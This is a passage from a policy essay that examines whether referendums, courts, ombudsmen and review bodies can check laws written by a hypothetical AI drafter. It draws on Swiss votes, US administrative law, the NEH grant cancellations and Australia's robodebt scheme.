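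In May 2026 Oregon's voters struck down an increase in the state gas tax that would have paid for roads and bridges. The Taxpayers Association of Oregon, whose leaders helped organize the petition for the vote, reports in *7 ways we're winning the Oregon tax war* (2026) that 83% voted against the increase. OPB's *La Grande's gas tax defeat echoes Oregon's rejection of state transportation funding* (2026) reports that the city of La Grande then proposed a local gas tax of five cents a gallon to repair its potholes, and that about 70% of voters there rejected it in November. The city now plans to repair its worst roads with the money it has.

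Missouri's veto in November 2026 protected voters from their own legislature. Republican lawmakers had redrawn the state's congressional districts to gain a seat, and opponents collected hundreds of thousands of signatures to put the new map to a popular vote. The state supreme court stopped officials from using the map before the vote, and 62% of voters then rejected it (Nichanian, 2026, *Missourians Veto New Gerrymander, and Make It Trickier for GOP to Adopt Another*). Without the court, the state might have used the map in that year's election before voters could reject it. Lawmakers can still try again in 2027 (Rosenbaum, 2026, *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A*), but a constitutional amendment that passed on the same day as the veto limits their power to ignore a popular veto.

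Uruguay's threshold is so high that forcing a referendum takes a national movement. Voters kept an amnesty for soldiers and police in 1989, then struck down parts of a privatization law in 1992 and a law opening up the state oil company in 2003. In 2022 they narrowly kept 135 articles of the government's "urgent consideration" law, which had nearly 500 articles on subjects from policing to schools. Opponents had chosen the 135 they disliked most, but voters had to keep or repeal all of them together. A drafter who packs many subjects into one law can therefore weaken a veto even without a second round of voting.

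### Does the threat make lawmakers compromise?

Swiss ministries send drafts of important laws to the cantons, parties and interest groups for comment before parliament sees them. Leonhard Neidhart argued in *Plebiszit und pluralitäre Demokratie* (1970) that they do so largely because of the referendum. A group that can collect 50,000 signatures can delay any law, so it is safer to satisfy it beforehand. If he is right, this is inhibitory control, because the veto affects laws even when nobody challenges them.

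The early history supports him. After 1874 a Catholic Conservative minority used the referendum against the governing Radicals, and by July 1876 voters had rejected laws on voting rights, banknotes and a tax on men exempt from military service, according to the Swissvotes database. The Radicals needed a way to pass their laws, and in 1891 they gave the Conservatives a seat in the cabinet. Today's governments include all the largest parties. Voters rejected 26 of the 40 laws they voted on up to 1931, but only 58 of the next 160, as one would expect if parliament had learned to write laws that could survive a vote.

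It could also have happened because voters became more trusting, or because groups began to challenge laws they had less chance of defeating. Sweden consults widely on its laws without giving citizens a comparable veto, so wide consultation doesn't require one. The referendum is probably a better explanation for the Conservatives' seat in 1891 than for the habits of Swiss ministries today.

Lawmakers can also compromise by adding spending to a law to win more votes. In 2017, Swiss voters rejected a corporate tax reform. Parliament then combined a new reform with about 2 billion francs a year for state pensions, and 66% of voters approved it in 2019. Supporters of each part got something they wanted, but voters who wanted only the pension money had to accept the tax changes too.

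Other legislatures have got around the veto. According to Ballotpedia's *How many veto referendums have there been in Colorado?*, most Colorado bills from the mid-1930s automatically carried a clause declaring them necessary for public peace, health and safety, which made them immune to a referendum. The practice became less automatic in 1997. In Italy, voters abolished state funding of political parties in 1993, and parliament soon brought much of it back as a refund of election expenses. Two months after Italian voters repealed rules for local services in 2011, the government reintroduced similar rules for services other than water. The Constitutional Court struck them down in 2012 because of the repeal.

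Switzerland's procedure for urgent laws is much harder to abuse. An urgent law can take effect before the vote, according to a fact sheet from the Swiss Parliament, but if voters reject it, it lapses a year after parliament passed it. Voters upheld the country's Covid-19 law three times under these rules. Under similar rules, emergency water rationing in the model regime could begin before a referendum and would still be open to one.

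### The CO2 Act

Swiss voters rejected a revision of the CO2 Act, the country's main climate law, on 13 June 2021, with 51.6% against. The revision would have cut emissions to half their 1990 level by 2030. It would have raised the maximum levy on heating fuels from 120 to 210 francs per tonne of CO2, added 30 to 120 francs to the price of a flight, and probably made petrol more expensive. Most of the revenue from the levies would have gone back to households and businesses, and the rest into a climate fund.

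As Neidhart would predict, parliament had negotiated for years, and every large party supported the result except the right-wing Swiss People's Party, which forced the vote together with oil and motoring groups. Two initiatives to restrict pesticides were on the same ballot and brought out rural voters who also tended to oppose the CO2 Act, so the act might well have passed on another date. In surveys after the vote, opponents' main concern was the cost.

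After voters rejected the law, Switzerland's old climate act stayed in force, and parliament extended the parts that were due to expire. The old act still became somewhat stricter. Its levy on heating fuels rose automatically from 96 francs to the act's maximum of 120 in January 2022, because emissions from those fuels had missed their 2020 target.

Parliament then wrote two replacements. The first, a climate law passed in 2022, set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and offered 3.2 billion francs in subsidies, mostly for new heating systems and clean technology. The People's Party forced another referendum, but 59% of voters supported the law in June 2023. The second was a new revision of the CO2 Act, which kept the target for 2030 but left out the flight levy and the higher maximum levy on heating fuels. Nobody forced a vote on it, and it took effect in January 2025.

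| | Rejected in 2021 | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Target for 2030 | Half the 1990 level | Half the 1990 level |
| Maximum heating fuel levy, per tonne | 210 francs | 120 francs |
| Flight levy | 30–120 francs | None |
| Start | January 2022 | January 2025 |

The veto delayed Swiss climate legislation by about three years and replaced charges on pollution with subsidies, which usually cost more for each tonne of emissions they prevent. But it also led to a law that a clear majority accepted and a net-zero target that the 2021 law did not contain. Whether the result was worthwhile depends on how much the delay mattered, which no popular vote can settle. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that serious gaps in Swiss climate policy had violated citizens' rights, so the veto did not excuse the state from its other duties.

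Voters rejected the first version of the electronic identity card in March 2021, mainly because private companies would have issued it, according to the Swiss government's *e-ID Act*. The replacement put the state in charge and, MyJoyOnline reports, kept each person's data on their own phone. Voters approved it with 50.39% of the vote. Parliament had learned from the first campaign which feature to change, which it could not have learned from the result alone. The CO2 Act campaign also singled out a feature, the levies, but parliament could remove them only by weakening the policy.

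### Spending, public opinion and reform

The strongest studies of direct democracy mostly concern votes other than those that strike down laws. Some Swiss cantons must hold a referendum on any new spending above a set amount. *Budget Referendums and Government Spending* (Feld and Matsusaka, 2003) compared cantons with and without this rule between 1980 and 1998, and estimated that it lowered spending by 19% in the median canton. Some of that difference may arise because thrifty voters choose strict rules. *Does Direct Democracy Reduce the Size of Government?* (Funk and Gathmann, 2011) followed the cantons from 1890 to 2000 and used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of the rule from that of voters' existing attitudes. It estimated a reduction of between 13% and 19%.

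These referendums are compulsory. An optional veto might reduce spending less, because somebody has to organize the opposition, although the American record on tax laws suggests that organizers are not hard to find. Lower spending also doesn't necessarily mean better policy. In the dry country, it might mean that leaking water mains aren't repaired.

Results are less consistent on whether direct democracy brings policy closer to public opinion. *Popular Control of Public Policy* (Matsusaka, 2010) covered ten issues across the fifty American states and found that policy matched majority opinion only 59% of the time, though states with the initiative did better than others by 18 or 19 percentage points. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) covered 39 policies and found a match about half the time, with the professionalism of the legislature, term limits and public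 attention making the most difference. *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy* (Leemann and Wasserfallen, 2016) found that direct democracy in the Swiss cantons brought policy closer to public opinion mainly where politicians and voters disagreed.

A veto alone shouldn't be expected to bring the same gains because, unlike an initiative, it can't fix policy when the legislature has never acted on what most people want.

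Most of the evidence on the pace of reform comes from case histories. The Swiss constitution has required a federal maternity insurance scheme since 1945. In 1987 and 1999, voters struck down laws that would have introduced one, and working mothers did not get paid leave until 2005, under a law that survived a referendum in 2004. But a review by the political scientist Kübler credits Swiss direct democracy with calmer politics, favourable conditions for growth and greater satisfaction with life. The review pools initiatives and referendums, and a rich, stable country may find it easier to hold many popular votes in the first place. Even so, Switzerland's prosperity is hard to reconcile with the idea that a popular veto brings government to a halt.

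### Minorities

Voters have often upheld laws that protect unpopular groups. Ballotpedia's list includes ten American votes since 1964 on laws that banned discrimination or recognized same-sex couples. Voters upheld seven and struck down three, including Maryland's ban on housing discrimination in 1968 and same-sex marriage in Maine in 2009. By comparison, they upheld only about a third of challenged laws across all subjects. In Switzerland, voters upheld a law against racism in 1994, registered partnerships for same-sex couples in 2005, a ban on homophobic discrimination in 2020 and same-sex marriage in 2021. There were few such votes, and legislatures may have avoided passing laws they expected voters to reject.

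Anna Christmann's *Damoklesschwert Referendum?* (2010) found signs of such caution in the Swiss cantons, where politicians facing a possible referendum tended to write stricter rules for recognizing religious minorities. Initiatives have done more visible harm, since they allow a majority to write new restrictions. Swiss voters used one to ban new minarets in 2009. Barbara Gamble's *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) found that voters restricted minorities' rights in more than three-quarters of the American cases she studied, but those cases included both initiatives and referendums.

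The best causal evidence comes from votes on individual people. Until 2003, residents of some Swiss municipalities voted by ballot on each foreigner's application for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet giving the applicant's origin, age, job and other details, so researchers could see much of the information voters had. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) covers about 2,400 of these cases from 44 municipalities. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than otherwise similar applicants from richer northern and western European countries. Origin affected the vote more than language skills, work or integration did.

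The Swiss Federal Court ended secret ballots on citizenship applications in 2003, partly because applicants have a right to know why the authorities refuse them and a secret ballot gives no reasons. Many municipalities then handed the decision to elected councils. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and compared naturalization rates before and after the change. Rates rose by about 60%, with the largest increases for the most marginalized groups and in places where voters were more hostile to foreigners. Unlike voters, who could refuse a qualified applicant for any reason, politicians had to justify a refusal and could be challenged in court.

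These were decisions about applicants, so the results don't mean that a popular veto on laws would increase discrimination by a similar amount. A voter thinking about a general law at least has to imagine it applying to friends and relatives. But a law that mainly affects one small group is close to a decision about individuals, and an AI drafter able to write very specific rules could produce many such laws. Courts are a safer place for these cases, because voters could be deciding about the family of seven almost by name, with no duty to explain themselves.

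### Vetoes without a parliament

Some lessons should apply no matter who writes the laws. Low signature thresholds lead to more votes, and turnout requirements give people who want to keep a law a reason not to vote. A veto also needs an independent court to stop the government from ignoring it or avoiding it by classifying a law as exempt. A replacement law works best when voters objected to something the drafter could change without giving up the policy.

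The Swiss compromises depend much more on having a parliament. The Radicals could placate their opponents with a seat in the cabinet, but an AI drafter has no seats to offer. Politicians also dislike losing referendums, whereas an AI drafter would have no reason to avoid a loss unless its mandate gave it one.

Parliaments also help challengers by producing a defeated minority that is ready to start a petition. The Swiss People's Party had fought the CO2 Act at every stage before it collected signatures, and Missouri's Democrats were in the legislature when the map passed. Both had lawyers, money and members who already knew what was wrong with the law. The model regime would have no such minority, so the farmer would have to start without any of these.

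The Swiss record also covers a fairly small number of important decisions. By the FSO's count, the total number of optional referendums rose from 188 in 2019 (*Politics*, 2020) to 209 in March 2024, or about five a year. Swiss citizens can't call a referendum against the ordinary regulations their government issues. Citizens in the model regime could challenge those too, and no country's record shows how a popular veto would work with that many texts.

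## Can courts, ombudsmen and review bodies check an AI drafter?

The farmer needs thousands of signatures to force a vote on the water law, but she can go to court alone. Countries differ in what she would have to prove there. American law on federal regulations is the most useful comparison, because regulators must give more written reasons than legislators or judges. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling describes her surprise at this difference in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice usually means that the agency's reasons don't hold up. Congress doesn't have to give such reasons for a statute. Suppose the dry country's courts hold the AI drafter to the agencies' standard for everything it writes.

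### Notice and standing

Her first argument might be that nobody gave her a chance to comment. The model regime includes no duty to consult, but American agencies have one, and ignoring it can be fatal. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on visa applications for skilled foreign workers, partly because the Department of Homeland Security had not invited comments. (Another federal court had upheld the fee.)

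A drafter with the same duty would rarely lose on this ground, since it could easily answer every comment. It would be harder to tell whether an objection could have changed anything. Tara Aida argues on Notice & Comment that the procedure is meant to improve rules by applying human intelligence to them, and that agencies undermine this purpose if they leave too much of the procedure to AI.

American courts can also disqualify an official with an "unalterably closed mind". Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, know of no case in which anyone has proved this, but they point out that an AI system's instructions could make it incapable of conceding an objection. If the drafter had been instructed to defend the cheap block per household whatever anyone said, the family of seven could prove it by producing the instructions, which nobody can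 do with a stubborn official.

The farmer must also have standing, meaning that the law harms her in a concrete way that the court could put right. Her higher water bill is enough, but AI authorship alone probably isn't, because it doesn't harm her concretely. Someone who thinks the drafter's mandate biases a hundred laws slightly against small farms would have to challenge a specific law that harms him.

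### Access to the record

American judges review a rule on its record, which should contain everything the decision-makers considered. *When Government Gets it Right* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2025) explains that under the presumption of regularity, courts start by assuming that an agency followed a valid process and described it truthfully, though not that its decision was reasonable or lawful. The presumption usually protects the government from questions about officials' motives and whether the record is complete.

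Dooling thinks AI turns this presumption into a serious obstacle. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), anyone who wants to challenge a rule for improper use of AI needs to know that AI helped write it. Agencies do not say which rules they drafted with AI, and it may not be evident from the text. But a judge will not let challengers look for evidence of something irregular unless they already have some.

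The public has never known whether agency staff, a contractor or a lobbyist wrote a given part of a regulation. Dooling considers this tolerable only as long as people can reasonably assume that the agency controls the writing. Contractors had already weakened that assumption. Dooling and Potter warn in *Regulatory Body Shops* that hiring firms to work on rules creates conflicts of interest and may leave an agency unable to do the work itself. Dooling argues that the assumption collapses with AI.

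The model regime solves half of this problem, because everyone knows that AI wrote the law. The farmer would still need the drafter's instructions, the data it used and the drafts it discarded. Jordan Ascher has suggested that a 1973 American precedent, which makes agencies disclose the technical basis of their rules, could also force them to disclose their use of AI. In *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, Dooling and Ascher review the debate and report a warning from the scholar Adam Crews that judges might respond by overturning the precedent, because judges today tend to ask where the statute requires such disclosure.

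The most revealing case so far concerns grants rather than regulations. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. When the grant holders sued, the government produced 27 documents as the record, none of which mentioned AI. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) recounts that she ordered the government to add what was missing, and it produced about 3,700 more documents.

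These showed how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had chosen many of the grants to cancel. One of its employees had pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He had not told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI. The agency's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used. When lawyers showed him some of its explanations, he agreed that they made no sense.

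So a determined judge can get past an incomplete record, but McMahon had an obvious reason to look further, because the first 27 documents did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants. An AI-written regulation would come with a long, orderly explanation that seemed complete. Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel argue on Notice & Comment that if a rule's stated reasons hold up, a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI. Judges have lately become more suspicious of the government in general. By November 2025, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) had counted over 60 cases in which courts distrusted what the government told them, up from over 35 two months earlier. That suspicion may help challengers for now, but a government's bad reputation would be an odd thing to rely on as a check on its drafting system.

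### What the judge tests

A rule is arbitrary if, for example, the agency overlooked an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Ascher and Lewis note that AI systems are prone to these faults. The systems may invent facts, lose track of a long record or agree too readily with whoever instructs them. Agencies that rely on mathematical models must already explain and defend their methods, so Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency using AI must explain how it chose the system, what it asked and how it checked the answers. They also think an agency breaks the law if it approves the result without properly considering it. A DOGE plan to repeal half of all federal regulations allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-written proposal.

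According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI, partly because it is generally impossible to work out how current systems reach their conclusions. So far, no court appears to have struck down a regulation because AI wrote it.

Scholars disagree about whether courts should check an AI drafter. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the use of AI will matter legally mainly where it makes an agency's work worse. Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, argues that it can be unlawful even when the text is good, because an official who has a duty to give reasons must also do the reasoning, and people do much of their reasoning by writing. Judges sometimes reach a conclusion, find that they can't write an opinion to support it, and change their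 minds. An official who only edits someone else's draft may never notice such a problem, because it is easy to accept the draft's framing. Dooling thinks junior staff may write for the agency because they are part of it, but contractors, lobbyists and AI systems may not because they are outside it.

Coglianese's test gives challengers fewer grounds as AI improves, while Dooling's would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Dooling's test is also harder to enforce, because a judge can find an invented statistic in a text but can't see whether anyone thought while producing it. It is unclear how her test would apply to the model regime, which has no official with a duty to reason. Dooling would say this is the regime's flaw, since she denies that AI systems can make decisions that depend on values. If they turn out to be able to, she could still say that citizens are owed a decision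 by someone answerable to them.

In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide whether relying on ChatGPT was arbitrary, which leaves part of the question open. But she did rule that the government could not treat ChatGPT as an independent actor and blame it for the result, which makes an AI's classifications the government's own once officials adopt them.

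ChatGPT had also left unusually clear evidence of discrimination. It classified a project on Chinese American veterans as DEI because the project would recognize their contributions, but cleared one on veterans in West Texas because it "focuses on veterans". An official who disliked the first project would seldom have written down why, and Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, calls such open proof extremely rare.

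The ruling assumes that an official picks the tool, writes the prompt and adopts the answer. In the challenge version of the model regime, nobody has to adopt the water law. The court would have to either hold the state responsible for whatever its drafter writes or trace each law back to the people who set the mandate, who may never have thought about water.

### Suspension and remedy

A case can take years, and the farmer has to decide what to plant this spring. She can ask the court to suspend the law until it rules, but she would have to show that she will probably win and that waiting would seriously harm her. McMahon suspended the grant cancellations in 2025, before the details about ChatGPT came out, because the evidence that officials had targeted particular viewpoints was already strong. A farmer whose case depended on the drafter's hidden instructions would have to persuade a judge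 without having seen them. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the groundwater from suspending the law.

If she wins, the court can strike down the law, but it can't write her a better one. Even the grant holders did not get everything they might have wanted. McMahon permanently barred the government from giving the cancellations any effect, but according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, she had earlier declined to order the agency to pay out the money because she believed only a specialized court could do so.

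An agency that loses in court because of bad reasoning can usually try again, either by explaining its original reasons more fully or by making a new decision for new reasons. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2020 when it blocked the first attempt to end a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. Redoing a regulation takes human staff months or years, which gives them a good incentive to get it right the first time. An AI drafter could reissue the same water tariff that afternoon with the judge's objections answered, and the farmer would have to start again at her own expense. Because redrafting would be so quick and easy, the risk of losing in court would create little incentive to get the first version right.

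### Reasons written afterwards

Courts do not normally let an agency defend a rule with reasons it thought of later. Phillips and Moffa (2026) explain in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* that judges look for the reasons the agency had at the time. The law requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but agencies expect to be sued, so they now publish very long explanations.

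AI makes it easy to satisfy this rule without respecting its purpose. Suppose officials exempt the bottling plants as a favour to their owners, then ask an AI for the best public justification. The AI might suggest protecting jobs in poor districts, and the officials could publish that justification on the same day as the law, even though it was not their reason for the exemption. American courts can reject such a justification if evidence shows it was contrived, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 with the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

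The same question arises in other countries about decisions in individual cases. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) asks whether the officials who hear appeals in Nevada may let AI supply their justifications, and discusses thinking as a duty that a decision-maker can't delegate. The AI is only finding arguments if the official has already made her decision, but it may well be deciding for her if she hasn't.

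When an AI drafter both chooses the tariff and explains it, the explanation could be wrong about what led to the choice, even though nobody is hiding a motive. One proposed solution is to have the system write out its reasoning step by step, but Elliot Ping, whose work Dooling and Ascher summarize, finds this interesting but too immature to solve the problem. A court would get better evidence from a rerun like the ones that could test the drafter for bias. If the drafter wrote the same tariff without the groundwater data, the groundwater was probably not the reason, or at least not a necessary one. It seems sensible to accept AI-written reasons as the reasons for a decision only if they pass such a test. The state would therefore have to keep the exact system and its inputs for as long as anyone could sue.

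### Laws that nobody wrote

Judges mostly ask whether a law is legal and whether its reasons make sense. They rarely ask whether a better policy was available, because choosing between reasonable policies is not considered their job. A judge also hears only from the parties to the case, who may not include the households that would be worse off if the farmer won.

Reviewing the reasons for a decision can reveal a neglected alternative. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a car safety rule because the regulator had never considered simply requiring airbags. The farmer could likewise argue that the drafter ignored a ten-year phase-out of the farm discount. But an AI could easily list fifty alternatives, including hers, with a plausible reason for rejecting each.

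A court usually has nothing to review if the AI drafter never writes a law, such as one that would protect a tenant farmer from her landlord. American courts can order an agency to act only if the law already requires that specific action, and even then they normally can't tell it what to decide.

Constitutional rights sometimes give courts stronger grounds to review policy. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had not properly calculated basic welfare benefits. Parliament had set children's benefits as a percentage of the adult rate without investigating what children need. The court gave parliament until the end of the year to redo the calculation, but did not set the amount itself. Parliament then raised the adult rate by five euros a month, left the children's rates unchanged, and added help with school lunches and trips. This was an improvement for many families,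 but it depended on a constitutional right, a court willing to enforce it and a parliament that obeyed the ruling.

### What an ombudsman can do

An ombudsman can act without a lawsuit. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, for example, takes complaints free of charge, can start an investigation without one, and can demand documents. The office can also criticize a decision that is legal but unreasonable or unjust. It could examine a thousand families' water bills together and recommend that the drafter include a cheap block of water for each person, which no court would order, but the recommendation would not be binding.

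Australia's ombudsman has investigated a large automated system, known as robodebt. From 2016 the welfare agency Centrelink compared the income people had reported every fortnight with their yearly earnings in tax records. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system often spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and worked out a debt. A student who had worked all summer and claimed benefits the rest of the year could appear to owe thousands of dollars.

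After many complaints, the Ombudsman published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* in April 2017. He found that letters were unclear and left out the telephone number of the team that could help, and that many people struggled to find old payslips. Centrelink accepted his recommendations and made the system easier to deal with. But he did not find that averaging income was unlawful, and the practice continued for another two and a half years. In November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government conceded that the debt had no legal basis. It later agreed to refund more than A$700 million. A royal commission found in 2023 that government departments had misled the Ombudsman during his investigation.

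The Ombudsman improved the scheme for thousands of people who would never have sued, but one lawsuit did more to end it. If anything, his report gave the government something to cite when critics attacked the scheme. An ombudsman for the AI drafter would need direct access to the system, to avoid relying on its operators' account of it. He would also need a broader brief than usual, since the Australian office investigates how officials administer the law, not whether the law is good.

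Some review bodies examine laws before they take effect. Germany's National Regulatory Control Council checks the government's estimates of what a draft law will cost citizens, businesses and public offices. This kind of check suits an AI drafter well, because the council could catch a false estimate while the text was still easy to change. But the council is not allowed to question a law's aims, so it could check the estimate of what the water tariff would cost farmers but not judge whether they should pay it.

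### Tracing power back to the people

American law mostly requires good reasons for a decision, while German constitutional law also requires that whoever made it was entitled to decide. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that an act of government should ideally be legitimate in substance and in person, and that both kinds of legitimacy must come from the people. Substantive legitimacy comes from voters electing parliament and from the rule that any interference with freedom or property needs a basis in statute. Personal legitimacy requires that the officials who exercise public power owe their posts to a government that parliament put in office. Private bodies may sometimes exercise public power, but only with a specific justification, such as superior expertise.

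A minister could use AI to write the water law without breaking this chain, as long as the cabinet proposed the law and parliament passed it. The challenge version of the model regime would break the chain, because the law would bind the farmer without any decision by parliament, an official or the voters. Superior expertise could hardly justify an exception for all legislation. Amending the constitution might not help, since Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect its basic democratic principles.

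The approval version has a better chance. The Basic Law says that the people exercise power through elections and other votes, and under this version they would approve each law themselves. But they would still not have chosen its drafter, and drafters can differ in their moral judgments. Engel and colleagues gave four AI models three versions of a well-known moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. In two versions, Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while the other three models were quite willing. A state that picks one company's model as its drafter therefore also picks some of the values in its laws, and on the German view someone answerable to the people should make that choice.

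Bresciani and Palmirani (2024), in *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process*, apply similar principles to parliaments in general. They consider AI that assists legislators mostly acceptable, but AI with legal authority to make binding decisions without them incompatible with basic constitutional principles. Their test is how much human involvement the law requires, regardless of how much takes place. A member of parliament who always votes as an AI recommends is therefore making a political choice, provided she is legally free to vote otherwise.

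This test is much more lenient than the one Ascher and Lewis apply to agencies, which are not allowed to rubber-stamp anything. The difference has some logic, since legislators may vote for a bill without giving a reason, and voters can remove them. But the formal test would be easy to exploit. A parliament could pass a thousand AI-written laws a year without reading them and still satisfy it, because every member could have voted no.

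## Who is able to contest, and does AI help them?

Pettit's test requires an equal share in control, so an equal legal right to challenge the water law is not enough. The farmer, the large family and the bottling companies can all go to court or collect signatures. But the companies employ lawyers who routinely read new laws, while the family may first learn of the tariff from its water bill. If only well-organized people can challenge laws in practice, everyone else has to hope that those people happen to want the same things.

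### Why small groups organize more easily

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups often fail to act on a shared interest. Suppose the exemption for five bottling plants saves each plant 2 million a year and costs each of five million households 2 a year. Challenging it in court would cost 50,000. The households would save 10 million a year in total, but none of them will spend 50,000 to save 2. If someone asks them all to chip in, each can reason that its own contribution won't decide whether the case goes ahead, and that its bill will fall anyway if the others pay. A single plant has enough at stake to pay for the whole defence.

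Olson thought large groups mostly overcame this problem by compelling people to join or by offering members something extra, such as insurance. His argument leaves out people who act from anger or a sense of duty, as some of Kingsland's residents presumably did, but few people feel that strongly about 2 a year.

AI weakens the argument where it makes a challenge cost less than one person has at stake. If the cost fell from 50,000 to 50, a typical household still wouldn't sue over the exemption, but the family of seven might well sue over its allowance if it was overpaying by 300 a year.

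### Whose comments change the rules

American regulation provides the best evidence of who contests and who succeeds, because agencies publish both the comments they receive and the rules they adopt. Rossi and Stack (2023) report in *Representative Rulemaking* that industry dominates most rulemakings and that many involve no citizens or public interest groups.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that businesses influenced the final rules but other commenters did not. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found something similar at a later stage, the White House budget office's review of more than 1,500 regulations. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups did.

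Wealth also matters among organizations of the same kind. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) covers all 264,709 comments on the rules that implemented the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. Wealthier organizations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to use their wording in the official explanations of the final rules. Organizations with more members did no better. Expertise seems to be the main reason for the wealthy organizations' success, since their comments had more legal and technical detail, while campaign donations explained little of it. An agency's use of a commenter's wording suggests that officials took the commenter's concerns seriously, but it doesn't show that the comment changed the rule.

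Ordinary investors' influence over US financial rules closely resembles that of citizens in the model regime. Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker used an AI model to classify more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission. They report in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that firms agreed with the commission's first drafts 64% of the time, while small investors agreed only 39% of the time. Small investors' views matched the outcome mainly when the commission dropped a proposal, so their participation works "more as a veto than a constructive force".

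Firms had much of their advantage before anyone could comment. About 15% of firms' responses came from firms that had also met officials, compared with 1% of small investors' responses. The study can't show that meetings or letters caused the results. Still, an equal veto would do little to correct unequal access to the people who write the AI drafter's mandate or supply its data.

### Going to court without a lawyer

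People who sued in US federal courts without a lawyer lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that cases with a self-represented party, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in 2025. Their share of civil cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. People had filed another 29,323 by May 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

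AI is the obvious explanation for the rise in self-representation. A detector found AI-written text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* questions the reliability of such detectors and points to other causes, including household debt and cuts at federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), Zhang, Esposito and Yang, who work for a company that produces AI benchmarks, compared these cases with prisoners' petitions and found that self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison. The comparison helps rule out causes that affect both groups, but not household debt, which mostly affects people outside prison. AI probably explains much of the increase, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect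 from that of economic hardship.

More people are going to court, but in Shah and Levy's data, outright wins stayed below 1% of the self-represented cases that ended within six months. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were so many more cases, many more people still got something.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law, yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of similar complaints without such signs. People may turn to AI when their case is weak, so the gap doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse. But the result supports Cohen-Sasson's distinction between access to justice and "access to drafting".

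The farmer's challenge to the water law also differs from most of the new cases. A person suing over a credit report or a foreclosure mainly has to tell her own story in the right form, while the farmer would have to find a legal error in someone else's long record. Shah and Levy saw little growth in self-representation in the group of complex cases that includes most reviews of official decisions, and Cohen-Sasson found that its share fell in Social Security and immigration cases. Current models may not be reliable enough for this work. Zhang and colleagues describe an October 2026 test of long legal tasks in which the best model fully completed only about a quarter.

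### Objections and appeals outside court

Tools for smaller disputes may help more, because the money at stake rarely justifies hiring a lawyer. Objector, a British service launched in 2025, charges £45 to check a planning application for grounds a neighbour could object on and draft the letter. Nobody appears to have published reliable figures on how often AI-written planning objections or benefit appeals succeed.

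American health insurance shows why such tools could matter. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that in 2023 patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims denied by plans on the federal insurance marketplace, but insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, patients made at most ten appeals and won about four. If AI raised appeals to 100 and the success rate fell by half, 22 patients would win. Claimable, a company that prepares appeals with AI, has reported winning more than three-quarters of them, but it doesn't compare its results with those of similar patients who wrote their own.

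The family of seven has this sort of complaint. The ombudsman would need to know little more than how many people live in the flat.

### Too much to read

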